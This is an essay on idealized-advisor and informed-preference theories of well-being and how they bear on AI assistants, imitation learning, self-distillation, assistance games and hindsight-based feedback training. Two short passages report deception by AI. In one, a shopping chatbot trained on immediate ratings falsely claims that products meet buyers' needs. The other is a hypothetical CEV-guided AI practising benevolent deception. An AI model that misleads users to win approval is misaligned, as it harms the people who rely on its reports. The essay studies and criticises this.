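Muehlhauser and crazy88 think the parliament answers three of Sobel's four objections. It gives the AI a way to combine conflicting advice, and it doesn't require one advisor to live many lives with amnesia between them, which avoids his two objections about amnesia. They admit that no member would have had all the experiences needed to compare every life, and that appointing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". They also worry that very accurate simulations might be beings we have moral duties to. A commenter on their post asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to comparing the well-being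 of different people.

The rules for a failed negotiation also matter. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a danger in Bostrom's original version, where a randomly chosen member decides if the parties can't agree. The note is about a parliament of many people, but the problem could arise within one person. Suppose that 99 idealized selves would each give A a life worth 1, and one who despises A would give A a life worth −100. If they failed to agree, A's life would be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 on average. The 99 would therefore do better to accept a life worth 0 than to let the negotiation fail, so a single hostile self could take away almost everything they wanted for A.

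Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge that a parliament also doesn't stop its members from thinking that A would be better off dead. If the members have all known much better lives, they may all misjudge A's life in the same way, and voting can't correct a mistake they all share.

### An accurate model of the person

Yudkowsky answered this objection in the comment where he traced the better-off-dead judgment to loss aversion. He added that the AI should give the idealized process an accurate copy of its model of the original person. The process could then predict how that person would experience a life, based on their own reactions rather than those of their idealized self. It would predict that modest improvements could bring the original person great joy.

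Giving the advisor a model of A deals well with mistakes about what A is like. The advisor then knows that A cannot taste the difference between the wines, that the squash player will lose his temper, and that A can be happy without any of the splendid experiences A+ has had.

However, an accurate prediction of A's life doesn't determine how much A+ values that life. Suppose A+ correctly predicts that A's life will contain 30 units of enjoyment and no great achievements. If A+ values enjoyment alone, it gives the life a value of 30. If becoming informed has also led A+ to subtract 40 from any life without great achievements, the value is −10, which is worse than death, valued at 0. A+ has made no mistake about A in either case. Yudkowsky's model would not help, because the change is in A+'s standard for a good life.

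Another part of his reply comes closer to solving this problem. Yudkowsky knows he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't want an AI to count this as a reason to give him heroin. He therefore prefers to judge the experiences he might have by his present values, instead of giving equal weight to whatever each possible future self would crave. If A+ has to use A's present values, it can't despise A's life unless A already values great achievements that much. This resembles Tubert's proposal to keep unmotivated desires fixed, and it has the same drawback, because a person's present values may undervalue something they would have to learn to love.

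It also requires the AI to separate a person's basic values from their beliefs. Yudkowsky's method is to build a model of how a person decides, replace the person's beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and run the model again. If someone is about to drink bleach because they think it is water, the revised model predicts that they would choose water instead. He conceded that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent values out of it would be difficult.

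Another commenter thought that an A+ with such a wonderful life would want to raise A to its own level rather than recommend death. An AI with enough power might be able to do this. But unless A wants to become A+, A+ could again be wanting for A what suits only A+.

### Galaxy Joe and the choice of advisor

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that people have a separate set of values that an AI could hold fixed while it corrected their beliefs. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he compares people with a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could give the robot more information and check that its goal stayed the same. But a person's beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and on the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's values are whatever the idealization produces.

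Carlsmith also thinks "full information" requires more than it seems to. A being that had it would need a mind far larger than a human one, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can explain its appeal only by comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz, and he thinks it is probably not conscious. The actual Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has gone badly wrong.

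Less exotic cases raise the same question. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might regard its effect as brainwashing before reading it and as insight afterwards. If full information includes reading the novel, the definition implies that the altruist should value what an egoist values. This looks like a false "yes" only if the novel changes people without correcting a mistake, and there is no independent standard of value for deciding whether it does.

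One could let people's actual attitudes determine how to idealize them. CEV does this in part, since Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people the way they want it to. Carlsmith replies that people can be as confused about this as about anything else, and that some would choose a procedure that protected their false beliefs. Asking how they would choose if idealized is circular, and it sets too low a standard, because someone who brainwashed a person into valuing only paperclips could probably also make that person approve of the brainwashing.

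Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* ends by treating idealized selves as "candidate advisors" without final authority. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost more than "galaxy Joe", a far more enhanced version of himself, partly because he can understand the ghost. As the ghost becomes stranger, he trusts it less, and deciding whether to follow it becomes less like discovering his values and more like creating them.

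This is close to Horne's suggestion that the actual Greenie should choose which of her idealized selves to follow. An AI designed this way might describe what several informed versions of a user would want and let the user decide. That seems wise for a choice of career, but less helpful when the user can't be consulted or when an addiction would determine which version the user chose.

Other critics doubt that idealized people would agree. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to giving extrapolated volition precedence over what people now want, even as an unreachable ideal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) presents CEV as a forerunner of its own approach but doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. Agreement among idealized people would not show that CEV avoids the conditional fallacy,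 because idealization might have produced that agreement by changing everyone in the same way, for example by making them all equally bored by detective novels.

### Informed preferences and AI assistants

Designers of ordinary AI assistants face a smaller version of the problem. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compares several goals an AI could have, including following instructions, satisfying the preferences people's behaviour reveals, and promoting their well-being. Another is to satisfy informed preferences, so that the AI does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed".

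Like Arbital's wording, this definition covers what the AI should do but doesn't specify whether it should act for the idealized user or the actual one. The omission matters a lot for assistants because many requests are for information. A student might ask why there are infinitely many primes. A fully informed version of the student would already know the proof and want no explanation for itself. To be useful, the assistant has to do what the informed student would want it to do for the actual student, who doesn't know the proof.

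The definition must also account for what the AI doesn't know. If an AI tried to pick whichever of Jackson's three drugs a fully informed patient would want, it would gamble on red or blue and never give the safer white one. It should instead consider what the informed patient would want a system that knows only what the AI knows to do. Smith's method, which weights the value of each outcome by the chooser's own probabilities, would also avoid the gamble.

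Gabriel also objects that an AI would have to correct the preferences it observes, so it could no longer simply learn them from behaviour, and that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person might still want to harm themselves or others. Unlike this second objection, the conditional fallacy also concerns good wants that full information would remove. Gabriel prefers to base an AI's goals on moral principles chosen by a fair process, which could combine a person's intentions and preferences with limits on what the AI may do.

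Four years later, in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling considered whether an assistant should help people choose what they "truly desire". They worried that users might come to depend on such an assistant and lose control of their lives. They proposed that an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits the user when asked to and in the way the user expects. Society's claims further limit what it may do.

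The request and the expectation belong to the actual user, so this proposal fits neither the example model nor the advice model. It handles requests for information easily, since a person who asks for film times expects to hear them. It does less well with benefits the user does not expect. Railton's traveller Lonnie asks for milk and expects it to help, but clear fluids would be better for him. An assistant that silently ordered something else would not benefit him in the way he expected. The assistant could instead tell him that he is probably dehydrated, and he might then ask for water. Yudkowsky similarly thought that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's volition "beyond the point where the friend would readily agree", but he thought an AI would need different precautions.

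If a user's preferences differ from those of their idealized self only because the user lacks a fact, telling them the fact removes the difference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution for such cases. But preferences also change because people drift, choose a new way of life, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences are then no more informed than the earlier ones, so there may be no informed preference for the AI to find. Having the AI satisfy present preferences instead is also risky, because it might shift or manipulate them.

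Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out collectively. A good assistant does not pretend to be certain what a person values. If a choice is really hard, it helps the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It might try to dissuade an angry person from hurting someone. Such an assistant could respond sensibly to the squash player without asking what he would want if he were calm.

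The proposal avoids much of the conditional fallacy because it doesn't define good help by what a transformed version of the user would want. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious which changes in a person's values an assistant may encourage. The ideal also can't be simply to give people as much information as possible, since a good assistant wouldn't tell a reader how a detective novel ends or tell Nate about his surprise party.

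### Judging by the user's later self

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a person's later preferences where CEV uses those of an idealized self. One of its constraints, reflective endorsement, concerns whether people still support how things went when they look back. *D*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*; *θ*<sub>T</sub>) is a person's dissatisfaction with a course of events *τ*, judged by the preferences *θ*<sub>T</sub> they have at a later time *T*. It is high if the person would then prefer a readily available change in the course of events, and low if they stably endorse what happened.

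This later self doesn't need full information and, unlike A+, will normally exist. But an AI choosing a course of events in advance must still rely on a conditional about whether the person would later endorse those events if they happened. The events can change the preferences on which that endorsement depends. Sidgwick saw this problem when he rejected a standard that would approve the life of a contented pig. If an assistant writes all of a user's letters until the user no longer cares about writing, the later user may not object, even though the earlier user, who wanted to learn to write well, might have. The constraint therefore needs to be combined with some other standard.

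One defence against this sort of result is to forbid an AI some actions regardless of what anyone would want. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because only idealized wants determine what is correct. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some benevolent deception. The floor would forbid this. It would also help with the tennis player from Sobel's objection to Railton, whose idealized self might want an AI to deceive him about how good winning the cup would be, so that he got more exercise and company. The honesty requirement rules this out, but it doesn't determine what is good for him, and above the floor the paper defers to people's differing values.

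### Shared reasons and permission to act

Actual users must decide whether to consult an AI and whether to let it act, whatever their idealized selves would want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant completed a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

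The researchers tailored the advisors to each person. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first advisor recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend. The second recommended it because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the first kind 31% of the time, the second 29%, and the third, which shared their values but opposed the decision those values favoured, 40%.

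This gives some support to Rosati's idea that an advisor's authority depends on a connection with what the person already cares about. People may accept unwelcome advice more readily if it appeals to their own concerns. But two of the three advisors recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. The third advisor may have come first partly because the other two split the support for that decision. Park and colleagues took the participants' values from a questionnaire. They did not estimate what anyone would want if fully informed, or test whether the advice was good for them.

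Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. Their choices moved by 12.9 percentage points towards the advisor that matched both their decision and their reasons, compared with the one that matched only their reasons. They could now also refuse all three advisors, and did so in 12% of cases when they would only be consulting the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The drafting tasks involved different situations, but the consulting and acting tasks involved the same ones, so the rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people distinguish advice from permission to act. The advice model doesn't make this distinction when designers turn it into a goal for an AI, so it can imply that the AI should do what A+ would advise, even if A would welcome the advice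 but refuse to let the AI carry it out.

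## AI systems trained to copy a better-informed agent

Engineers often train an AI system by having it copy an expert, a method called imitation learning. The expert may be a person or another program, and it often has information that the learner will lack when it works alone. For example, a program that teaches a robot to cross a building may have the full floor plan, while the robot has only a camera. The learner then tries to do what a better-informed agent would do, just as the example model has A do what A+ would do, and it can go wrong in a similar way. The two problems are alike only in structure, and this research doesn't address the conditional fallacy, but machine learning researchers can measure how much worse the learner does because of the mistake.

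### Averaging over what the learner cannot see

Let *s* be the full state of the world, which the expert sees, and *o* what the learner observes. Several states may look the same to the learner. In training, the learner adjusts its action probabilities to match the expert's as closely as it can. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what perfect training of this kind produces:

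*π*<sub>learner</sub>(*a* | *o*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | *o*) · *π*<sub>expert</sub>(*a* | *s*)

The left side is the probability that the learner takes action *a* after observing *o*. The right side is the expert's probability of taking *a*, averaged over the states that *o* allows and weighted by how often each one occurs in training. The learner cannot tell these states apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them, and the average is the closest match. If the expert never takes a particular action in these states, the average is zero, and the learner never takes that action either.

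In the film example, the expert knows when the film starts and turns up at that time. A learner that thinks 7 and 9 are equally likely turns up at each time half the time and never checks which is right. It earns 5 on average, though checking would earn 9. More practice would not help, because the learner already matches exactly how often the expert turns up at each time.

The copy can do even worse than a sensible guess. Suppose the film starts at 7 on three days out of four. Always going at 7 would earn 7.5 on average. The expert goes at 7 on three quarters of days, so the copy does too, but without knowing which days are the right ones. It is therefore right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 and earns 6.25 on average.

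Weihs and colleagues built a game called Poisoned Doors to show how badly a learner can do by copying a better-informed expert. One door has a reward of 1 behind it but opens only with a fixed code. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen afresh each game, has a reward of 2, and the rest have a penalty of 2. The expert knows where the 2 is and opens that door. A learner that copies the expert doesn't know, so it opens one of the unlocked doors at random. With four doors, it loses an average of 0.67 per game, although it could earn 1 per game if it learned the code.

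In the tests, pure imitation scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, scored 0 because it almost never finds a long code by chance. Standard combinations of the two methods scored −0.17, so learning from the expert first left the system worse off than having no expert.

They also varied how much further the expert could see than the learner. In a simple grid world, they trained learners with a fixed range of vision to copy experts with the same range or a longer one. They repeated each pairing 25 times and tested every learner on 200 games. The learners did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even a little further. However, the largest differences in vision did not always give the worst results.

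### Planning as if uncertainty will vanish

A planning program can make a related mistake without copying anyone. Exact planning for an agent that cannot see the full state weighs gathering information along with every other action, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain. But exact planning takes too much computation for most large problems. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut known as QMDP, which first solves the easier problem where the agent sees everything. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible with full knowledge, and let *b*(*s*) be the agent's probability that the state is *s*. QMDP chooses the action with the highest value of

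Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *b*(*s*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*)

QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one action (Spaan 2012, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). It plans as though A were about to become A+, whereas the imitator acts as A+ would act now.

In the original film example, QMDP correctly chooses to check, because it scores checking at 10 − 1 = 9 and either guess at 5. But the score for checking doesn't reflect the value of the information it provides. To see this, suppose the agent can also wait as often as it likes, with each wait reducing its reward by 0.5 and revealing nothing.

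| Action | QMDP's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 | 5 |
| Check | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 8.5 at best |

QMDP assumes that the agent will know the starting time after waiting, just as it would after checking, so it chooses waiting, which has the smaller penalty. But the agent still doesn't know the starting time after it waits, so the scores stay the same and it waits again. After twenty waits, the penalties add up to the value of the film.

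Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, discuss a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door is worth 100, opening the other is worth 0, and listening subtracts 1 but reveals where the tiger is. Opening a door at random is therefore worth 50, and listening first is worth 99. Arora and colleagues conclude that QMDP would never listen. This is true of a system that copies an informed solver, because the solver already knows where the tiger is. But by the formula above, QMDP scores listening at 99 and each door at 50, so it would listen. That score doesn't depend on the information listening reveals, so QMDP would instead choose an action that revealed nothing if it subtracted less than 1.

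Arora and colleagues also prove that the expected value of information is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. A solver that never takes purely informative actions therefore loses at least the value of the information minus the reward given up to get it, which in the tiger puzzle is 50 − 1 = 49.

Their proof assumes that rewards depend on the state and the action, not on what the agent knows. It therefore doesn't cover Nate, whose surprise party is worth nothing to him once he knows about it, or the wine drinker whose tastes change with learning. These machine-learning examples resemble only part of the philosophers' problem, because the expert and the learner have the same goal throughout, and full information removes only the reason to look for more information.

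### Learning from an expert without always copying it

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it get more reward than any learner without that information could. The paper sets out conditions that an expert must meet if a learner is to find its own best strategy from the expert's advice alone. For experts that don't meet these conditions, the paper's method also uses rewards from the environment, and it outperformed a range of other methods in simulated mazes and video-game worlds.

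Weihs and colleagues use rewards in a similar way but let the learner switch between copying and trial and error from moment to moment. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second copy of the expert that has only the learner's information. It then measures the difference *d* between what the expert does and what this copy predicts, and gives imitation the weight

*w* = *e*<sup>−*αd*</sup>

where *α* sets how quickly the weight falls. Learning from rewards gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. If the copy can predict the expert well, the expert is probably not relying on hidden information, and the learner can safely imitate it. ADVISOR scored 1 on Poisoned Doors, the most a learner can reliably get. In a simulated home, it reached a given position 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the task was to find an object, though, reinforcement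 learning alone finished slightly ahead, at 31.6% against 29.9%.

Another approach is to have the learner copy an expert that relies less on its hidden information. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which concerns language models that carry out tasks, describes a trade-off in which an expert that uses more hidden information performs better but is harder to copy. It proposes an expert that behaves as much like the informed one as it can while staying within a fixed distance of what an uninformed one would do. This resembles van Roojen's proposal to idealize A less, and it raises the same question of how much is enough. Engineers can at least answer it by trying several distances and seeing which learner does best.

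A learner can also infer what the expert is trying to achieve and work out for itself how to achieve it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives the example of a robot that picks fruit. If a fruit looks almost ripe, a sensible robot would turn it on the branch to inspect it from all sides. An expert who already knows which fruit is ripe never does this, so a robot that copies the expert never learns to. The paper's method starts with a range of possible rewards, uses the expert's behaviour to judge which are likely, and then plans with the robot's own limited information. The robot can therefore conclude that it should turn the fruit, even though the expert had no reason to. But the method depends on its starting assumptions about rewards, because many different goals could explain the same behaviour.

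### Language models whose teacher sees the answer

In 2026, researchers found a similar problem in self-distillation, a method for training language models. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher gets extra information about a problem, such as a worked solution. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's, even though the student will not have that information when people use the model.

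Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how the solution changes the teacher's reasoning. They took 100 maths problems that a seven-billion-parameter model solved in at most half of its attempts, and counted uses of ten words that tend to mark doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check". Length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

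| What the model saw | Score | Length | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and the solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and the full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The answers with the full solution were much shorter, but this explains only part of the difference, because the rate of words expressing doubt also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

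Kim and colleagues next trained one version of the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and another on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the original model scored 54.8%, the version trained on unaided answers 51.0%, and the version trained on aided answers 20.2%. On an easier set of problems, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. Kim and colleagues think the version trained on aided answers had learned a confident style of reasoning that makes sense only for someone who has seen the solution.

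The aided answers were also about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so the model might have done worse only because it learned to reason less. To test whether the loss of doubt itself does harm, Kim and colleagues trained a model with ordinary rewards for correct answers but penalised words expressing doubt. Its scores fell, though by less than when it learned from an informed teacher. This is good evidence that suppressing the words contributes to the damage, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of less doubt from the effect of less effort. The penalised model also wrote shorter answers, and a word like "check" often begins useful work.

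Self-distillation sometimes helps. In chemistry, it made answers shorter and more accurate. The chemistry questions came from only six main types, which the model met in both training and testing, and doubt is of little use on familiar problems. The maths training used about 14,000 different problems, and the tests contained unfamiliar kinds.

The comparison with the film is inexact because a student model working on a maths problem has every fact it needs and lacks only the result of reasoning about them. It is more like the person who is bad with figures and copies an A+ who can read a loan agreement unaided. Kim and colleagues also measured the doubt that the model wrote down while reasoning, not the questions it asked users, so a model that learned from an informed teacher might still ask users as many questions as before.

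*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that the solution is not the only cause of the trouble, and that seeing it does not always make a better teacher. The paper compares teachers that see the full solution, only the final answer, or an unrelated problem with its solution. One model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in training, and changing the answers that its teacher saw did not prevent this.

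*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tests the teacher's choices directly, starting from about 150 points where a model's reasoning had gone wrong. Either the model or a version of it that saw the solution chose how to continue, and the researchers measured how often the continuation led to the right answer. The informed choice raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but it made no clear difference for larger models. Success went from 73.7% to 74.3% with four billion parameters, and from 80.5% to 79.3% with eight billion. A teacher that sees the answer may therefore be no better at choosing the next step for a student that doesn't. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may behave differently.

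*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews attempts to fix self-distillation. One method shows a teacher the answer without the problem to measure how much of its guidance comes from knowing the answer, then removes that part, which keeps the student's expressions of doubt stable. Another gives the teacher only the criteria for a good answer, so that it can approve several lines of reasoning. This improves accuracy very little, and criteria written by people work far better than criteria written by a model. DemoPSD still shows the teacher the solution but ignores the teacher wherever its predictions differ too much from the student's, much as ADVISOR does. According to the review, the solution distorts only a small fraction of the teacher's word choices, so ignoring the teacher selectively need not discard much of its useful guidance.

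### Helping with a goal that only the person knows

An assistant can also learn to promote a person's goal without copying the person at all. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but at first only the person knows what the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the total that both players try to maximise as

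*J* = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sup>H</sup><sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sup>R</sup><sub>*t*</sub>; *θ*)]

Here *R* is the reward at time *t*, which depends on the state *s*, the person's action *a*<sup>H</sup> and the assistant's action *a*<sup>R</sup>. The factor *γ* can make later rewards count for less, and *θ* is the person's goal, which the assistant has to infer.

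An assistance game is close to the advice model because the assistant helps the person achieve their goal without adopting it as its own. A system that copied a filmgoer would learn to go to the cinema. An assistant succeeds if the filmgoer gets there on time, so it may look up the starting time and tell them. If it is unsure which film the person wants to see, it has a reason to find out.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the design. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs, so the assistant cannot consider them one by one. They compared this assistant with two others trained by imitation. One learned to copy a simulated builder who knew the design, using 10,000 recorded games from which the design had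 been removed. The other received further training on the actions of a skilled human assistant.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated builder |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 245 |
| Copy of a builder who knew the design | 2.3% | 240 |
| Copy with further training on a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

Laidlaw and colleagues set the copy of the builder to act only when it predicted the builder's next move with confidence. Such predictions were rare, so the copy did almost nothing, whereas the copy in the film example guesses wildly.

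Even with the right goal, an assistant trained in the assistance game with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm also did very little, because its early blocks were mostly wrong and it learned to avoid placing any. With several improvements to the method, it still built only 7.2% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded by having the assistant predict the design and the person's next actions, and then plan with those predictions. Real people gave this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on human examples and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove the others.

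The method needs a realistic simulation of the person, but the simulation can itself be idealized. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated builders that only maximised their reward. After three minutes, these had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. They were also poor at predicting what real people would do. An assistant that practises only with such builders learns to help people much more capable than its users. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of real players and finished 26% in three minutes.

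An assistance game also assumes that the person knows their own goal. This is reasonable for a builder with a blueprint on the screen, but less reasonable for Railton's traveller Lonnie, who wants milk and doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or for someone whose tastes are changing. An assistant could treat Lonnie's goal as feeling better and work out the rest, but the game's designer has to choose that goal over drinking milk.

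### Judging advice after the outcome

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's replies and training favours the ones they prefer. People usually judge a reply as soon as they read it, before they know how well it served them. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, warn that an AI adviser trained to seem helpful at that moment may overstate unexpected good or bad features of an option. In their numerical example, a rational user gains nothing from such an adviser, even though everything it says is accurate. They suggest that users could instead judge the advice after acting on it.

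Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put this into practice with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. The chatbot sees the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. In training, a larger language model simulated the shopper's decision, its outcome, and a judgment of the chatbot. One version of the chatbot was trained on judgments made straight after the conversation, and the other on judgments made after the simulated shopper had found out whether the product met their needs.

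Delaying the judgment changes what the chatbot gains by misleading people. An immediate judgment depends on what the shopper expects, so the chatbot can improve it by raising expectations. A later judgment depends on a simulated outcome. Because the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims about the product, exaggerating can't improve that outcome, even if the simulation is inaccurate. In one example, the version trained on immediate judgments falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer needed, while the version trained on later judgments said that none did.

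Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people. A decision scored 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, and up to 1 if the product met it, depending on how cheap it was compared with the best alternative.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
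| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of decisions | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate judgments, at least in shopping. But the researchers gave participants their requirements, such as a certain screen resolution, so the study doesn't show whether hindsight helps people who are unsure what they want. Since the chatbot could see most of the relevant facts, the study mainly tested whether it reported them honestly, not whether it would tell someone to find out more.

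Hindsight resembles the advice model because the judge knows the outcome but assesses advice to a shopper who didn't. However, a judge with hindsight can also know too much. Liang and colleagues had their simulated judge choose between two conversations at a time, as is common, and such choices can hide how much better one outcome is than the other. Suppose an assistant can tell the filmgoer either to go at the likelier time or to check first. Checking gives the filmgoer 9, a right guess gives 10 and a wrong guess gives 0. A judge who looks only at the outcome prefers the guess when it is right and checking when it is wrong. If the assistant is 75% sure of the time, guessing wins three quarters of the comparisons, although it averages only 7.5. Training on such comparisons would favour guessing whenever the assistant was more than 50% sure, but guessing is better only above 90%. The problem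 goes away if the judge scores each outcome on a scale and training uses the average.

### Learning to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on human feedback can also discourage an assistant from asking clarifying questions. The training compares single replies, but a clarifying question is useful only because of what happens later in the conversation.

Suppose a user has a ticket for a film and asks an assistant when it starts. Two cinemas are showing the film, one at 7 and the other at 9, and the user has not said which cinema the ticket is for. With the same values as before, and 1 subtracted if the user has to answer a question, a guess is worth 5, while asking which cinema and then giving the right time is worth 9. A rater who judges only the next reply may still prefer the guess, because the user learns nothing from the question itself. A rater who knows which cinema it is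 will prefer a reply that gives the right time, and may see the question as a waste of effort. That rater is judging as A+ would, because A+ does not need the question. An AI that aimed to satisfy informed preferences could make the same mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose, as future work, turning conversation into an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a task to complete, and the assistant would talk to it over several turns. Another model would judge at the end whether the task was done, so the assistant would get credit for a question that led to a better answer later. Their Minecraft assistant learned by watching the builder and never had to put a question into words.

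The simulated user could also know too much. If its instructions describe the whole task, it can answer any question about the task, but a real user may have forgotten which cinema the ticket is for. Let *r* be the probability that the user can answer, and suppose the assistant guesses if they can't. Asking is then worth 10*r* + 5(1 − *r*) − 1, or 4 + 5*r*. Guessing without asking is worth 5, so asking is better only if *r* is above 20%. With a simulated user who always knows, asking is worth 9, so the assistant would learn to ask even when hardly any real user could answer. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could also train the simulated user on real people's conversations, which might teach it to be unsure about things people are often unsure about.
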